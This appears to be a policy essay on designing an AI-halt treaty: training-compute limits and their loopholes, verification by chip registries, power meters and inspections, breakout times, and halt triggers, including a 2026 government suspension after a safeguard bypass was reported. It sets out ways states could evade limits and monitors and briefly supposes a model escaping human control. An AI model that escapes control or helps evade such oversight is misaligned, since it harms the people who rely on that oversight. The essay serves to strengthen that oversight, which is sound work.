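Scher and colleagues define the limits in their draft by the number of operations a training run uses, measured in FLOP. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and leave smaller runs alone. It would separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Its definition of a training run expressly includes reinforcement learning. The draft counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total, so a laboratory cannot lower its count by calculating with less precise numbers.

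Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, for two main reasons. Nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a run of a given size will produce a stronger model by then.

The post-training limit matters because a state that stops all new pretraining will still have its old models, and could make them much stronger with RL. To close one loophole, the draft counts any further training of a model made before the treaty entered into force as post-training, even if it looks like more pretraining. In a standby agreement, the cut-off should instead be the day the halt begins. If the treaty enters into force in 2027, A's laboratories will have built many new models by January 2030, and resuming the pretraining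 of one of them could fall under the limit of 10^24 instead of the post-training limit of 10^23.

The definition also has no rule for adding successive runs together. A laboratory could train the same model in five runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each and claim that no run broke the limit.

The draft's hardware rule leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100-class chips unmonitored on the assumption that they would be too slow for an illegal run. Sixteen such chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, they would need four years to reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the assumption holds for that limit. But they would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about five months and the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks, so the rule gives little protection against a secret attempt to improve an existing model.

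A related version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how such limits would work day to day. Under its Article IV, a state must report a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts and supply the training code. If the treaty's agency neither responds within thirty days nor gives notice that it needs longer, the run counts as approved. The Executive Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

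Approval by silence is a sensible rule in quiet times. During a halt it would reward a state for flooding the agency with reports.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They kept them in the draft to make it more concrete, but think such details "plausibly wouldn't be included in the agreement itself". They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They are right that the numbers should be easier to change than a halt treaty's main promise, but the numbers should be in an annex that exists at signature, since a missing annex can hold up the whole treaty.

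### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers owe extra safety duties, but none of them stops training. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold for the same duties. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, a period that either can extend to six. Under the Act's recitals, the total includes the operations used for pretraining, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning.

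California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no rebuttable presumption. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP soon became outdated. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than that to train, often much less. Kaplan added that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single run. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If A and B had copied California's threshold into a treaty,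 a halt could have allowed training of some of the world's strongest models to continue.

Kaplan's point is limited, though. Computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A treaty could therefore cap the computing power each laboratory uses for all research in a month, as well as for each run. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from customer use of the same chips, which is harder than measuring the computing power used in one declared run.

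### How a fixed number wears out

Suppose A and B write a training limit of 10^24 FLOP into the agreement's main text in January 2027. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then by January 2030 a developer could train a model within the limit that would have taken 27 times as much compute in January 2027.

The threefold rate comes from research published in 2024 and is probably too slow now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. If efficiency improved faster by the same proportion, the yearly factor would be 3^1.9, or about 8. This estimate is rough because extra computing power explains part of the rise in scores. But Kaplan also thinks better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so a drafter should plan for a factor nearer eight than three.

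| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP in January 2030 matches at signature | Limit needed in January 2030 to stop the same models | Time until the limit is twice as loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 7.6 months |
| 5-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^21 | 5.2 months |
| 8-fold | 5.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 4 months |

With fivefold or eightfold annual gains, the limit that A and B would need in 2030 is below 10^22, the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring. Laboratories could therefore carry out training runs that the draft was meant to ban without having to report them. The hardware rule would weaken in the same way. With threefold annual gains, work that takes sixteen chips in 2027 would take the equivalent of about 0.6 of a chip in 2030.

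This erosion is worse under a standby agreement than under MIRI's treaty, because researchers keep improving their methods until the trigger is met. MIRI's restrictions on research should slow the erosion from the start.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If a jump like that happened between yearly reviews, the next review could come months too late.

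A limit on loss would keep its meaning better, since loss measures the result of training instead of the effort, but laboratories might reach the limit with little warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November. From there, OpenAI would take about eleven weeks to reach 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, at the faster rate and nearly a year and a half at the slower rate. The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed pretraining work, which it could do only once.

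A training limit constrains performance even less if models reason for longer. If, hypothetically, extra reasoning made a model perform like one with three times as much training, then even at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2030 would match one trained with 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at signature. The eightfold rate probably includes some of this effect, because the index tests models that reason before they answer.

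Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a different gap. B could train a small copy with 10^23 FLOP, using the answers of a 2029 model that took 10^26. The copy is unlikely to be much better than the original, so distillation mainly spreads existing capability. That spread still matters if the halt is meant to keep a dangerous ability in a few monitored places. The remedy is to count the operations used to generate the training data, as the EU's recitals do, and to check which model produced it.

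A laboratory can also spread one run over many sites. A hundred clusters of sixteen chips, running at half speed, could complete 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if communication between them added no time, though in practice it would add a good deal. MIRI's draft treats chips that are networked to work together as one cluster, so the run would be illegal wherever the chips were. The FLOP limit forbids the same runs however they are distributed, but distributed training weakens the hardware rule as a safeguard and is difficult to detect.

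### Ships, missile defences and chemicals

Earlier negotiators faced the same problem with warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and capped each power's total battleship tonnage. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns bigger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number, and the naval powers built many right up to both limits. Because the treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count against its carrier allowance. The London Naval Treaty closed that gap in 1930, before the ship was finished.

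A and B should expect the same with FLOP. Laboratories will plan runs of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and look hardest for improvements in whatever the treaty doesn't count. But tonnage limits stayed mostly effective for a decade, since clever design could not make a 10,000-ton ship match a 35,000-ton one. The parties to the Washington treaty could therefore wait eight years before holding a conference on technical developments. Over the same period, a FLOP limit would become 6,561 times looser, even at the threefold annual rate.

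The treaty also named the ships that each navy had to scrap, which left nothing to interpret. A halt could similarly start with each side listing its strongest existing models and giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of their weights. The parties could keep using the listed models but would have to explain any change to the weights.

The drafters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 partly foresaw the technology that later caused problems for it. The treaty defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Another article banned the development and testing of space-based systems. An agreed statement added that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the parties would discuss specific limits on them.

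In October 1985, when the United States wanted to develop lasers and other space-based defences, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It argued that the treaty's definition of an ABM system covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972, so the two sides could develop and test newer systems in space and had promised only to discuss limits before deploying them. Critics, including Senator Sam Nunn and several of the treaty's negotiators, answered that the word "currently" in the definition introduced examples, so the ban applied to any technology. The administration said it would keep its programme within the older reading anyway. Congress later used its control of funding to enforce that commitment, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

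Both sides found support in the same few words because the statement on future technology required the parties to talk but didn't make clear what they could do in the meantime. A 2027 agreement would repeat the mistake if it defined training as "currently consisting of" pretraining and RL and promised consultations on anything else. If A then found a way to improve models without pretraining or RL, it could keep using it while the diplomats consulted.

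The Chemical Weapons Convention handles new inventions better. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The convention's three schedules list particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may examine, but they don't limit the definition. Chlorine isn't on the schedules because industry uses it so widely, but Syrian forces still violated the convention when they used it as a weapon. The definition also covered Novichok agents before the parties added them to the schedules.

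The criterion does not transfer directly to AI. Few chemical plants have a reason to make nerve agents, but nearly every AI laboratory wants a more capable model, and no inspector can see what a laboratory's staff intend. The criterion's test of types and quantities is still useful. A company that claims to need a chemical for pesticides must hold an amount that makes sense for pesticides. Similarly, a laboratory that claims to be training a weather model should be using weather data and an amount of computing power that fits the job.

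### A layered clause

Together these precedents suggest a definition in layers. The main text states what the halt is meant to stop, whatever the technique, and an annex turns that into numbers. The numbers expire on fixed dates, and a presumption settles what a laboratory must do while anyone is in doubt. A and B might write:

1. *Covered training* means any process that creates an AI model or changes its weights, and whose purpose or likely effect is general capability greater than that of the party's own reference models, listed in Annex A. It includes methods unknown at signature.
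2. The parties shall treat training above a limit in Annex A as covered training unless the agency finds otherwise. For a new model, all operations count, including reinforcement learning and the generation of training data. For a model that existed when the halt began, all operations since that day count together.
3. The agency may find that training below the limits is covered training. It shall judge likely effect from the method, the data and the computing power used.
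4. During a halt, a laboratory shall not start or continue training above a limit while the agency is deciding. The agency shall decide within fourteen days, and its silence does not permit the training.
5. The limits in Annex A halve every 1 January and 1 July unless the parties or the agency set others under the annex procedure. The agency shall also review them within thirty days of learning of a method that halves the computing power needed.

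If the annex starts with MIRI's figures, six halvings reduce the limits by January 2030 from 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^22 for new models, and from 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^21 for existing ones. This more than offsets a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If efficiency rose eightfold a year, the limits would be eight times too loose by then, so the agency would have to act between the fixed dates. A and B may find the automatic cut easy to accept in 2027, because the limits don't restrict anyone until a halt begins.

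In 2030, a hospital in B that wanted to train a tumour-detection model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP would be over the limit. It would have to show that its data consisted of scans and wait up to fourteen days for permission. This would be a nuisance, but a tolerable one if the agency had enough staff. A laboratory in A that wanted to give its strongest model another month of RL would have to stop at once and would probably not get permission to continue.

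A new method that fell below both limits would be harder to deal with. A's laboratories could use it until the agency made a finding under paragraph 3, so dangerous training might continue for days or weeks. The alternative is to ban every method that the treaty does not list. MIRI's draft partly does this with a whitelist of approved techniques for runs above the monitoring threshold. A whitelist gives stronger protection, but somebody has to keep it up to date for every small business that trains a model. It would work best during a halt and only for general-purpose models.

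The head of a data centre can tell from the limits what to switch off immediately, so the broad wording of paragraph 1 need not cause the halt to fail in a crisis. The purpose guides the agency when it handles an exception or a surprise. The agency would have real power under this clause, and a state that distrusted its staff could object that "likely effect" lets them ban whatever they dislike.

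The words "the party's own" in paragraph 1 also determine who gains from a halt. If A's strongest model were the reference for both states, B could use small, efficient runs during the halt to close part of its seven-month gap. With separate references, the gap would stay roughly the same. A common FLOP limit would favour the side with better methods, because it gets more from each operation. A and B will probably replace the numbers many times, but they should choose the reference and what counts towards a limit in 2027, while they are less sure whom the choice will favour.

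## Timing the verification duties

The limits in Annex A would reassure a rival only if inspectors could tell when a laboratory had crossed them. Governments like to put off inspection because it is intrusive and the methods keep improving. Before A and B postpone any verification duty, they should ask whether they could still add it once the treaty was in force. The records of four earlier treaties suggest that A and B could often add a new technique later but would struggle to add a new right of access.

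### What four treaties could add later

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans germ weapons but has no system for checking that states have given them up. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add verification. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, the chairman's draft combined declarations with random visits and investigations of suspected weapons work. More than fifty governments supported it as the basis for a deal. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported. The American negotiator argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to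 verify compliance and would put security and business secrets at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). In December the United States proposed ending the whole process, and the members suspended their review conference on its last day, Brugger reported. Twenty-five years later, Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, was still discussing what such measures should cover.

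By 2001 the ban had been in force for 26 years, so the United States lost nothing under the treaty by refusing the protocol. It also had more to protect than in 1972, because it had since developed a large biotechnology industry. A and B should expect their AI companies to become harder to inspect as they grow and have more to protect. The protocol also faced problems besides timing. A vaccine plant can make weapons, so a ban on biological weapons is hard to verify at any date, and some observers thought other governments would have blocked the text even if the United States had accepted it.

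The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required inspections. States without nuclear weapons declared their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the declarations. But its inspectors had little power to look for anything a state had left out. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting regularly.

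The IAEA could strengthen some of its inspections without new consent from states. From 1995 it used its existing rights to introduce new techniques, such as swabbing surfaces at declared sites for traces of undeclared work. Wider access needed new consent, so in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol that each state could accept or refuse. More than 140 states have since brought one into force, so duties added late can still gain wide acceptance. But the protocol took six years to write, even after the discovery of a hidden bomb programme, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

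The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, but most of its monitoring network is running. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 to build 337 stations and laboratories that detect explosions and sample the air. About nine-tenths are finished, and the network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments paid for it because the data are useful whether or not the ban takes effect. Russia kept its stations running after it revoked its ratification in 2023. On-site inspections, the most intrusive part of verification, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

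The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union included inspections from the outset, with twelve kinds of on-site inspection and permanent teams at the gates of certain missile factories. Each side wanted cuts in the other's missiles and could not get them without admitting inspectors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept invasive checks. But the talks lasted from 1982 to 1991, and they might have failed without Mikhail Gorbachev's new openness. The inspection rights also ended when START expired in December 2009, and the two countries then went about sixteen months without inspecting each other's strategic weapons.

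State A can refuse to sign a treaty unless state B admits inspectors. Once both have signed, B can refuse a new check and keep whatever it already gets from the treaty. If A has already paid for its own chip registry, B can also hold out for better terms. But A and B don't have the nine years it took to negotiate START. As a compromise, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

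### What inspectors would check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that each side is telling the truth about the large-scale computing it declares and that it is not hiding any other such computing.

Verification starts with each state declaring its AI data centres, its chips and the large jobs they run. These declarations mainly give inspectors something to test, because self-reporting does not replace outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also stresses.

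Each state would also keep a chip registry, which owners would update after every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that new chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than twenty plants make them. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which they consider too easy to hide.

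Inspectors then visit the declared sites, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras so that nobody can remove or alter chips between visits. They can also watch the gates, as the START teams did.

Inspectors can't tell from a chip count what the chips are doing. The simplest check on chip use is to switch the chips off and make sure they stay off, but A and B will want to keep serving customers. Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with everything else. The slow link can carry text answers to customers but not the constant updates that a large training run needs, and inspectors can verify the limit from the cabling without seeing any code. The limit would work less well against reinforcement learning, because a model being trained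 that way spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether chips are training models or serving customers. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and serving customers uses 20%. A state could disguise training by running it at half speed, and it would only take twice as long. Scher and Thiergart would make this harder by letting inspectors see the code once, record the power pattern of an approved job, and then watch only for departures from that pattern.

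Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator told the truth about what its chips were running during that time, and the trusted centre only has to report whether they match.

Whistleblower channels and staff interviews can expose almost any violation, including banned research that uses few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking research limits. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, since a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

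### How mature the methods are

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. States could probably get round these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three, which need relatively little preparation, rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

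If each approach had a 30% chance of catching a given violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape all six about 12% of the time. With only the three that rely on people, the violator would escape 34% of the time. The real figure for those three is probably higher, because a small, loyal team could evade all of them at once.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, use a simpler division into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They report that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Most of the methods above seem to fit these headings:

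- *Oversight*, such as inspections, interviews and whistleblower channels, needs no new technology, only permission.
- *Proof*, such as rerunning a job or showing cryptographically what a chip did, works in principle, but against a determined state it needs hardware that both sides trust. Nobody has built a data centre like that.
- *Infrastructure*, such as secure chips, network taps and sensors, is the least ready. In August Barnett wrote that chip-monitoring mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

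The toolmakers also need guidance from governments. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by a developer of verification tools, asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check, because some tools can verify only one claim. A and B could answer in 2027 by listing their priority claims in the treaty.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who work on site and question employees could already make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for data centres that inspectors know about, but finding the others is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can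 pass for a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. They report that public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They can't rule out a secret site with 100,000 chips if a state deliberately hides them, though such a site would be difficult to conceal.

### Breakout time

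A violator's breakout time is how long it needs, from its first breach, to gain a dangerous lead. The term comes from nuclear policy. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A halt can hold only if the other side can detect a breach and respond before the breakout time runs out.

Suppose the halt begins in January 2030 and, with B's methods, a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An H100-class chip running at half its peak speed performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second. If B has 10,000 of these chips hidden, the run takes 10^7 seconds, or 3.8 months. If preparation and post-training add two months, B's breakout time is 5.8 months.

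Under a treaty whose inspectors have been at work since 2027, A needs two months to detect the run and two more to respond. Under one whose parties start building the registry and admitting inspectors only when the trigger is met, detection and response take sixteen months, because the setup takes a year.

| B's hidden chips | Training run | Breakout time | Checks already running (4 months) | Checks built after the trigger (16 months) |
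|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 months | 40 months | In time | In time |
| 10,000 | 3.8 months | 5.8 months | In time, with 1.8 months to spare | 10 months too late |
| 100,000 | 0.4 months | 2.4 months | Too late | Too late |

The two-month detection time is the weakest assumption. A site with 100,000 chips is the easiest to find but gives A the least time, so inspectors would have to find it before B starts training. A site with 1,000 chips might go unnoticed for years, but it would also need years to finish training.

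The same inspections give less protection against A. Its methods are seven months ahead, so if efficiency triples each year, it needs about half as many operations. With 10,000 hidden chips, its run takes two months and its breakout time is four months, as long as detection and response take.

Breakout time also shrinks during the halt if research continues. If efficiency tripled in a year, B's run on 10,000 chips would take 1.3 months and its breakout time would fall to 3.3 months. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. A and B therefore have to verify the limits on research too, or keep making detection faster.

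B could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and training on a million declared chips. The run would take little more than a day, so the two months of other work would make up almost all of B's breakout time. A would know about the expulsion at once, but could lose weeks arguing about whether it proved anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A could then respond to the expulsion without proving what B was doing.

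### What has to run before any trigger

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each measure would take to develop and introduce. The dates in the last column are January 2030 minus the longest time in each range.

| Measure | Lead time | Latest safe start for January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | January 2029 |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | January 2029 |
| Jointly monitored gates | Under 2 years | January 2028 |
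| Power-pattern checks | Under 2 years, plus time to make the equipment | Before January 2028 |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | 1–3 years | January 2027 |
| New chips with built-in security | 2–5 years | January 2025 |

A and B don't know when the trigger will be met, so the quick measures should start at signature, along with joint research on the slow ones. A data centre that both sides trust could take years, since both would have to be confident that no supplier had tampered with its hardware. New secure chips may not be ready by 2030 even if work starts at once, so the treaty has to work without them.

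Some delays also do more lasting harm than others. Barnett classes a failure of chip monitoring as reversible, since engineers can improve the method or, at worst, switch the chips off. Losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse. The creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The chip registry should therefore come first, even though it is one of the quickest measures to build, because every month without it more chips go to places where nobody is recording them.

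### The objections

Both governments will object that inspections allow spying, because an inspector who can tell whether a laboratory is training a forbidden model may also learn how its permitted models work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, and the United States raised it as part of its case against the biological weapons protocol.

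Scholars in both countries reply that cryptography can largely remove the conflict. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one side run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the same case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The mathematics is sound, but it can't help if a supplier has hidden a back door in the chip that performs it. Until both sides trust the hardware, they will have to rely on cruder protections. They can count chips, which reveals few secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who occasionally need to see code could live on site for a time with restricted communication home. What the inspectors learn may be out of date within months or a couple of years if AI is advancing quickly.

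Inspections burden companies and could give whoever runs them too much power. Baker and colleagues would confine verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would spare universities and small businesses. But that would miss some runs above Annex A's limits, so the smaller sites would need at least registration and occasional visits. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any use of a verification device to shut chips down. This matters because Article VII of MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance.

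The third objection is that methods chosen in 2027 will be obsolete by 2030. This is a good reason to keep techniques out of the treaty's main text, but not to put off agreeing on access. The IAEA could introduce swabbing in 1995 because its inspectors already had the right to enter the facilities. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body leads research into better methods. If the current methods can't give enough assurance, the state must power the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This default would protect A and B if a method failed, and would give a state that wanted to use its chips again a reason to help develop a better method.

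Finally, A and B might pay for years of inspections and never need a halt. The inspections could still be partly worth the money, since governments valued the test-ban network's data even without a treaty in force. A registry and regular visits would similarly give A and B early warning of each other's progress. Barnett also argues that slowing or steering AI would require largely the same system as stopping it.

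### Settled duties, adjustable techniques

| Duty | Label | What the text might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline declarations | Settled now | Each side lists its AI data centres, chips and strongest models within 90 days of signature, and updates the list every quarter |
| Access to declared sites | Settled now | Inspectors may enter, count chips, install cameras and interview staff, starting when the first list is due |
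| Access to suspected sites | Settled now | Inspectors enter within 72 hours of a request |
| Whistleblower protection | Settled now | Staff may report to the agency directly, and neither state may punish them |
| Dispute steps | Settled now | The accused state explains within seven days and gives any further access within fourteen; refusal is a violation |
| When the checks fall short | Settled now | During a halt, the chips stay off until the agency is satisfied |
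| Techniques for checking chip use | Procedure settled now | The agency approves new methods, and those in the first annex apply until it does |
| Size of site exempt from regular visits | Procedure settled now | The agency resets it every six months, and the old figure halves if it fails to |
| Checks on the rules that replace a halt | Left open | Nothing, since nobody knows what those rules will be |

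The deadlines are illustrative, but they have to fit within the breakout time. If the accused state takes the full seven days and then the full fourteen, the dispute uses up three weeks of the four months in the example. Military data centres would need separate access rules but would still have to be declared.

These duties should not have to wait for the treaty to enter into force. Otherwise, A and B could end up with working sensors but no on-site inspections, as has happened with the test-ban treaty. International law lets states agree to apply parts of a treaty provisionally from signature, and A and B could do this with the declarations and access rights. If either legislature refuses to admit foreign inspectors before approving the treaty, the two governments could still set up a preparatory commission in 2027, start the registry, and let their engineers test the equipment together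 at one volunteer data centre in each country.

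## Choosing an automatic, discretionary or delegated trigger

Inspectors may discover in January 2030 that one of A's laboratories has lost control of a model, but training will continue until the trigger creates a duty to stop. A will worry about having to stop on weak evidence, and B will worry that A can argue its way out of stopping even when the evidence is strong. Negotiators will be tempted to leave this clause vague because of both worries.

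### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger has eight parts. The indicator is what somebody observes or measures, and the threshold is how much of it is too much. The agreement must specify who reports the indicator, who decides what it means, and the voting rule and time limit for that decision. It must also state the first response and what happens if nobody decides in time.

In the closest real case of a discretionary stop, the US government improvised most of these. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), researchers at Amazon then reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,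 passed their findings to the US Treasury secretary. About a day later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether there was any danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details, and said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

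On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The other restrictions would remain "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later he withdrew them all, ending a suspension that had lasted 18 days. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

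| Part of the trigger | The June 2026 suspension |
|---|---|
| Indicator | A way round one model's safeguards |
| Threshold | None published |
| Who reports | Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and makes models of its own |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary |
| Voting rule | None, since one official decided |
| Time limit | None |
| First response | A licence requirement for foreign users, which in practice switched the models off for everyone |
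| If nobody decides | The restrictions stay |

The government acted within about a day, and a halt may need that speed. But B could not have relied on such a stop, because the order restricted the use of two models and left Anthropic free to train the next one. Its legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law, and an Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

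Rasser argues that the government needed a standing process to test Amazon's claim and choose a proportionate remedy, even if its technical case was sound. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly asks for a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model's deployment. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a fair criticism of a trigger with no threshold, although Anthropic had an interest in making it.

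### Three ways to decide

Under an *automatic* trigger, a fact named in the text starts the halt without a vote. Under a *discretionary* trigger, the governments decide at the time, as Washington did in June. Under a *delegated* trigger, the text names the person or body that will decide.

Between two rivals, a discretionary trigger usually gives each of them a veto. Drafters can avoid this by reversing the burden, so that after an automatic alarm or an official's decision, the halt goes ahead unless the states vote against it by a deadline. A state that opposes the halt then no longer gains by dragging out the talks, because it has to persuade its rival to vote against the halt in time.

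Which of these A and B should choose depends a good deal on how often the alarm will be wrong.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a real danger appears. A yearly test catches 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe years. In 1,000 such years, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would give 140 alarms, of which 45 (about 32%) would be correct and 95 false. Although the test is quite accurate, most of its alarms would be false because safe years are much more common than dangerous ones.

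A second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, changes the picture:

| The alarm counts if | Real dangers caught, of 50 | False alarms in 950 safe years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given test is positive | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both tests are positive | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Either test is positive | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |

Requiring both tests makes alarms far more reliable but misses 19% of real dangers instead of 10%.

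After the first alarm, the chance of real danger is 32%. No government would shut down its AI industry for a year on an alarm that is probably false, but it would be reckless to carry on training as usual. The solution is to stop briefly and run the second test during the stop. If the second test is also positive, the chance of danger rises to 81%, which easily justifies a long halt. If it is negative, the chance falls back to 5%, where it was before the first test.

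A short stop also loses little work, because laboratories save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest one. Suppose the second test takes a month and a real danger has a 10% chance of doing its damage in that time. Training through the month then carries a 3.2% chance of the damage. The pause is worthwhile if the damage would be more than about 31 times as bad as losing a month of training. A model that escapes human control could easily do that much damage.

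A and B should expect such pauses. With these figures, the first test gives an alarm in 14% of years, so there is a 36% chance of at least one pause in three years. About two in three pauses will prove unnecessary. The negotiators should tell both governments this before they sign.

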